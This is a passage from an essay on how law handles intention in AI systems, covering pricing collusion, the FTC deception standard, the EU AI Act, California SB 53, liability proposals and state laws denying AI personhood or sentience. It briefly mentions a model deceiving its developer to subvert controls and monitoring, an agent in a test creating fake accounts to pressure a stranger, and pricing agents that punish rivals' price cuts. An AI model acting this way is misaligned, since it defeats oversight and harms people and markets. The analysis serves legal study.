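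A law that forbade high prices without requiring an agreement could punish firms whose prices are high for innocent reasons, such as a popular product or a shortage. We know that the competitive price in the simulation is about 1.47 because the researchers wrote the demand formula, but a judge has no such formula. Requiring an agreement protects honest firms from having to prove that their prices are fair, and a law without that requirement would need another way to protect them.

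A more promising approach might be to test the software. An inspector could run copies of two firms' pricing agents in a simulated market, force one to cut its price, and see whether the other punishes it. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the test would have to include the whole set-up, not just the model and the prompt.

### Rules about misleading people

Consumer law in the United States has a rule against deception that doesn't require an intent to deceive. Under the standard the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The dealer would be responsible for the chatbot's claim about the brakes even if everyone at the dealership believed it. Omissions count too, so a pitch that mentioned the mechanic's visit but left out the verdict could also break the rule.

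This standard treats an honestly mistaken seller the same as a liar. That is a fault in a philosophical definition of deception, but less of one here, because the FTC's first aim is to stop the practice, and buyers also need protection from false claims made in good faith.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear about whose purpose matters. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion, and the Act's preamble adds that the company behind the system need not have intended the harm. But "purposefully" still implies a purpose. If that purpose must be a human's, a chatbot that picked up a deceptive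 sales pitch in training might escape the ban. If a technique can be purposeful because of how it works, the ban covers the chatbot, and a court that read the Act this way would be accepting something close to a functional definition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

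The only purpose in that clause appears to be the model's. If machines cannot deceive, as some hold, no such incident could occur and no company would ever have to report one. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect, and this reading would also keep the state from learning about the cases the clause is meant to cover. A functional reading largely avoids these problems. It may sometimes be too broad, but that would do little harm, because the clause requires a report and doesn't make anyone guilty.

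| Rule | What has to happen | Whose purpose counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone states a falsehood, knowingly or recklessly, for another person to rely on | A person's |
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Competitors agree not to compete | People's, since they have to agree |
| FTC deception standard | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Nobody's |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Deceptive techniques distort behaviour, with significant harm or a likelihood of it | Unclear for the techniques, nobody's for the distortion |
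| California SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls, raising the risk of catastrophe | Apparently the model's |

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should not depend on finding intentions in AI programs. They think present systems have none, at least not in the way humans do, and that the people who build and use the systems should be responsible for the risks. Courts already have two ways to decide a case without establishing what someone was thinking. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat a person who knew an injury was certain as though they had wanted it. Or they can measure conduct against a standard, as when a careless driver has to pay for a crash nobody wanted. Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would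 hold the people who build and use it to a standard such as reasonable care.

They argue that the usual reason for examining a speaker's actual state of mind doesn't apply to programs. We protect honest mistakes so that people won't be afraid to speak, but a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They also argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

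Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list the crimes of a person who has committed none, and it invents some, with dates. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, and think its designers should have chosen the training material with care, filtered and tested the output, and warned users. They also think a user who publishes the list should have checked it first. In a similar case, Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025.

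The proposal hardly depends on the claim that AI lacks intentions. Even if researchers showed that some model had them, its owner would still be the one able to pay compensation and shut it down. That is a considerable strength, because judges could award compensation without first settling what an intention is.

Even if a program isn't afraid to speak, the company that owns it can be. If a firm has to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician, it may train its chatbot to say nothing about politicians' crimes, including the real ones. Ayres and Balkin argue that listeners' rights wouldn't justify a subjective standard for AI, but the company would still have an incentive to keep its chatbot silent.

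Under a standard of reasonable care, the first victim of a new kind of behaviour may also get nothing, because the tester can argue that nobody would have foreseen it. Before AISI's test in July 2026, a tester could have argued this about an agent that created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. Any competent tester should now expect that an agent might do so. Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, in areas where the law already imposes it on humans.

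Intention can also affect the size of a penalty. In US copyright law, wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, against an ordinary maximum of $30,000. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model cannot infringe wilfully. So a firm whose staff deliberately copied 1,000 novels would risk $150 million, while one whose system did the same without anyone's knowledge would risk $30 million. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody should gain a legal advantage by using a machine instead of people. However, a firm that left the system running after the first complaint would itself be acting wilfully.

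The proposal may not help with pricing. A court could presume that a pricing agent intended high prices, but a human manager may lawfully intend the same thing, and the case would still lack an agreement.

### Attributing the intention after all

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the opposite approach. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a set of factors. The system would not become a legal person, and the people and companies behind it would still be responsible for its conduct. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate status (who has rights) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility).

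This would let a court distinguish two chatbots that make the same false claim about a car's brakes. One has no record of the brakes and guesses, while the other has the service record and contradicts it whenever the brakes are bad. A buyer can recover losses from the dealer in either case, but the second dealer has a more serious problem to fix, and a court might reasonably impose a larger penalty. Tests like those of Ward and colleagues, which check whether a system would have acted differently if the outcome had already been certain, could supply evidence. Unlike a human defendant, a program can be rerun with one fact changed, if its owner has kept the logs and the model.

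The approach would be expensive, however. Each side would hire experts to argue about what counts as an intention, and the company would hold most of the evidence. For the brakes, the FTC's standard protects the buyer much sooner.

Designing AI agents to follow the law may also require a version of intention that applies to machines. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design agents that obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. An agent that has to obey the law against fraud needs some version of "intending to deceive" that applies to its own plans. If its designers decided that it couldn't commit fraud because it had no intentions, that law would give it no reason to tell the truth.

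### Laws that deny personhood or sentience

Several US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to machines. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, other software and all machines from the legal definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

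A law that makes companies pay for accidents can make people safer. Suppose an accident would cost $10 million, and a safeguard that costs $50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of it from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save the company an average of $100,000 a year in accident costs, so the company has a good reason to install it. If the AI system were instead a legal person with $10,000 in its own account, and only the system were liable, the safeguard would save at most $100 a year on average, and the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

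The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill still in a House committee in spring 2026, shows how legislators can prevent that arrangement. Under the bill, an AI system cannot be a person, own property or bear liability. Its owner or user is responsible for any harm it causes, and its developer may also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Calling a system "aligned" does not by itself excuse anyone. Because a company could try to get the same protection by putting the system in a subsidiary with almost no assets, the bill also lets courts hold the parent company liable if it deliberately underfunded the subsidiary. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified in favour, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*.

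Legal personhood need not free humans from responsibility, though. Shruti Rajagopalan points out, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, and that each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents may have no such human. Ohio's bill is weakest in this case. If an agent pays for its own servers and nobody can trace who started it, declaring that it isn't a person doesn't give its victims anyone to sue. They would need another rule, such as one requiring server companies to know whose agents they host.

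Ohio's bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Refusing to count machines as persons is only a stipulation, but whether a system can feel is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows how to answer it. The bill covers every kind of AI, including future ones, so it rules out machine sentience by definition. Rost reports that when someone asked the sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image.

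We can test the sentience clause by removing it, as Thomsen did with the word "human" in Hart's definition of punishment. Without the clause, the owner would still be responsible for harm, the system still couldn't be a defendant, and the label "aligned" would still excuse nobody. The clause therefore doesn't help protect victims, and Tennessee's law has no such clause, at least according to FastDemocracy's summary.

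The clause could cause some harm if the science changed. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He doesn't think those odds justify precautions now, but he objects that the bills contain no way to correct a mistake. He also worries that officials will treat the question as settled and stop looking into it. He compares this to US funding for gun violence research, which collapsed after Congress passed a law in 1996, even though the law didn't ban the research. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly admits, since the AI bills don't restrict research money.

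Rost proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A legislator with that aim could let the sentience clause expire and keep the liability rules permanently.
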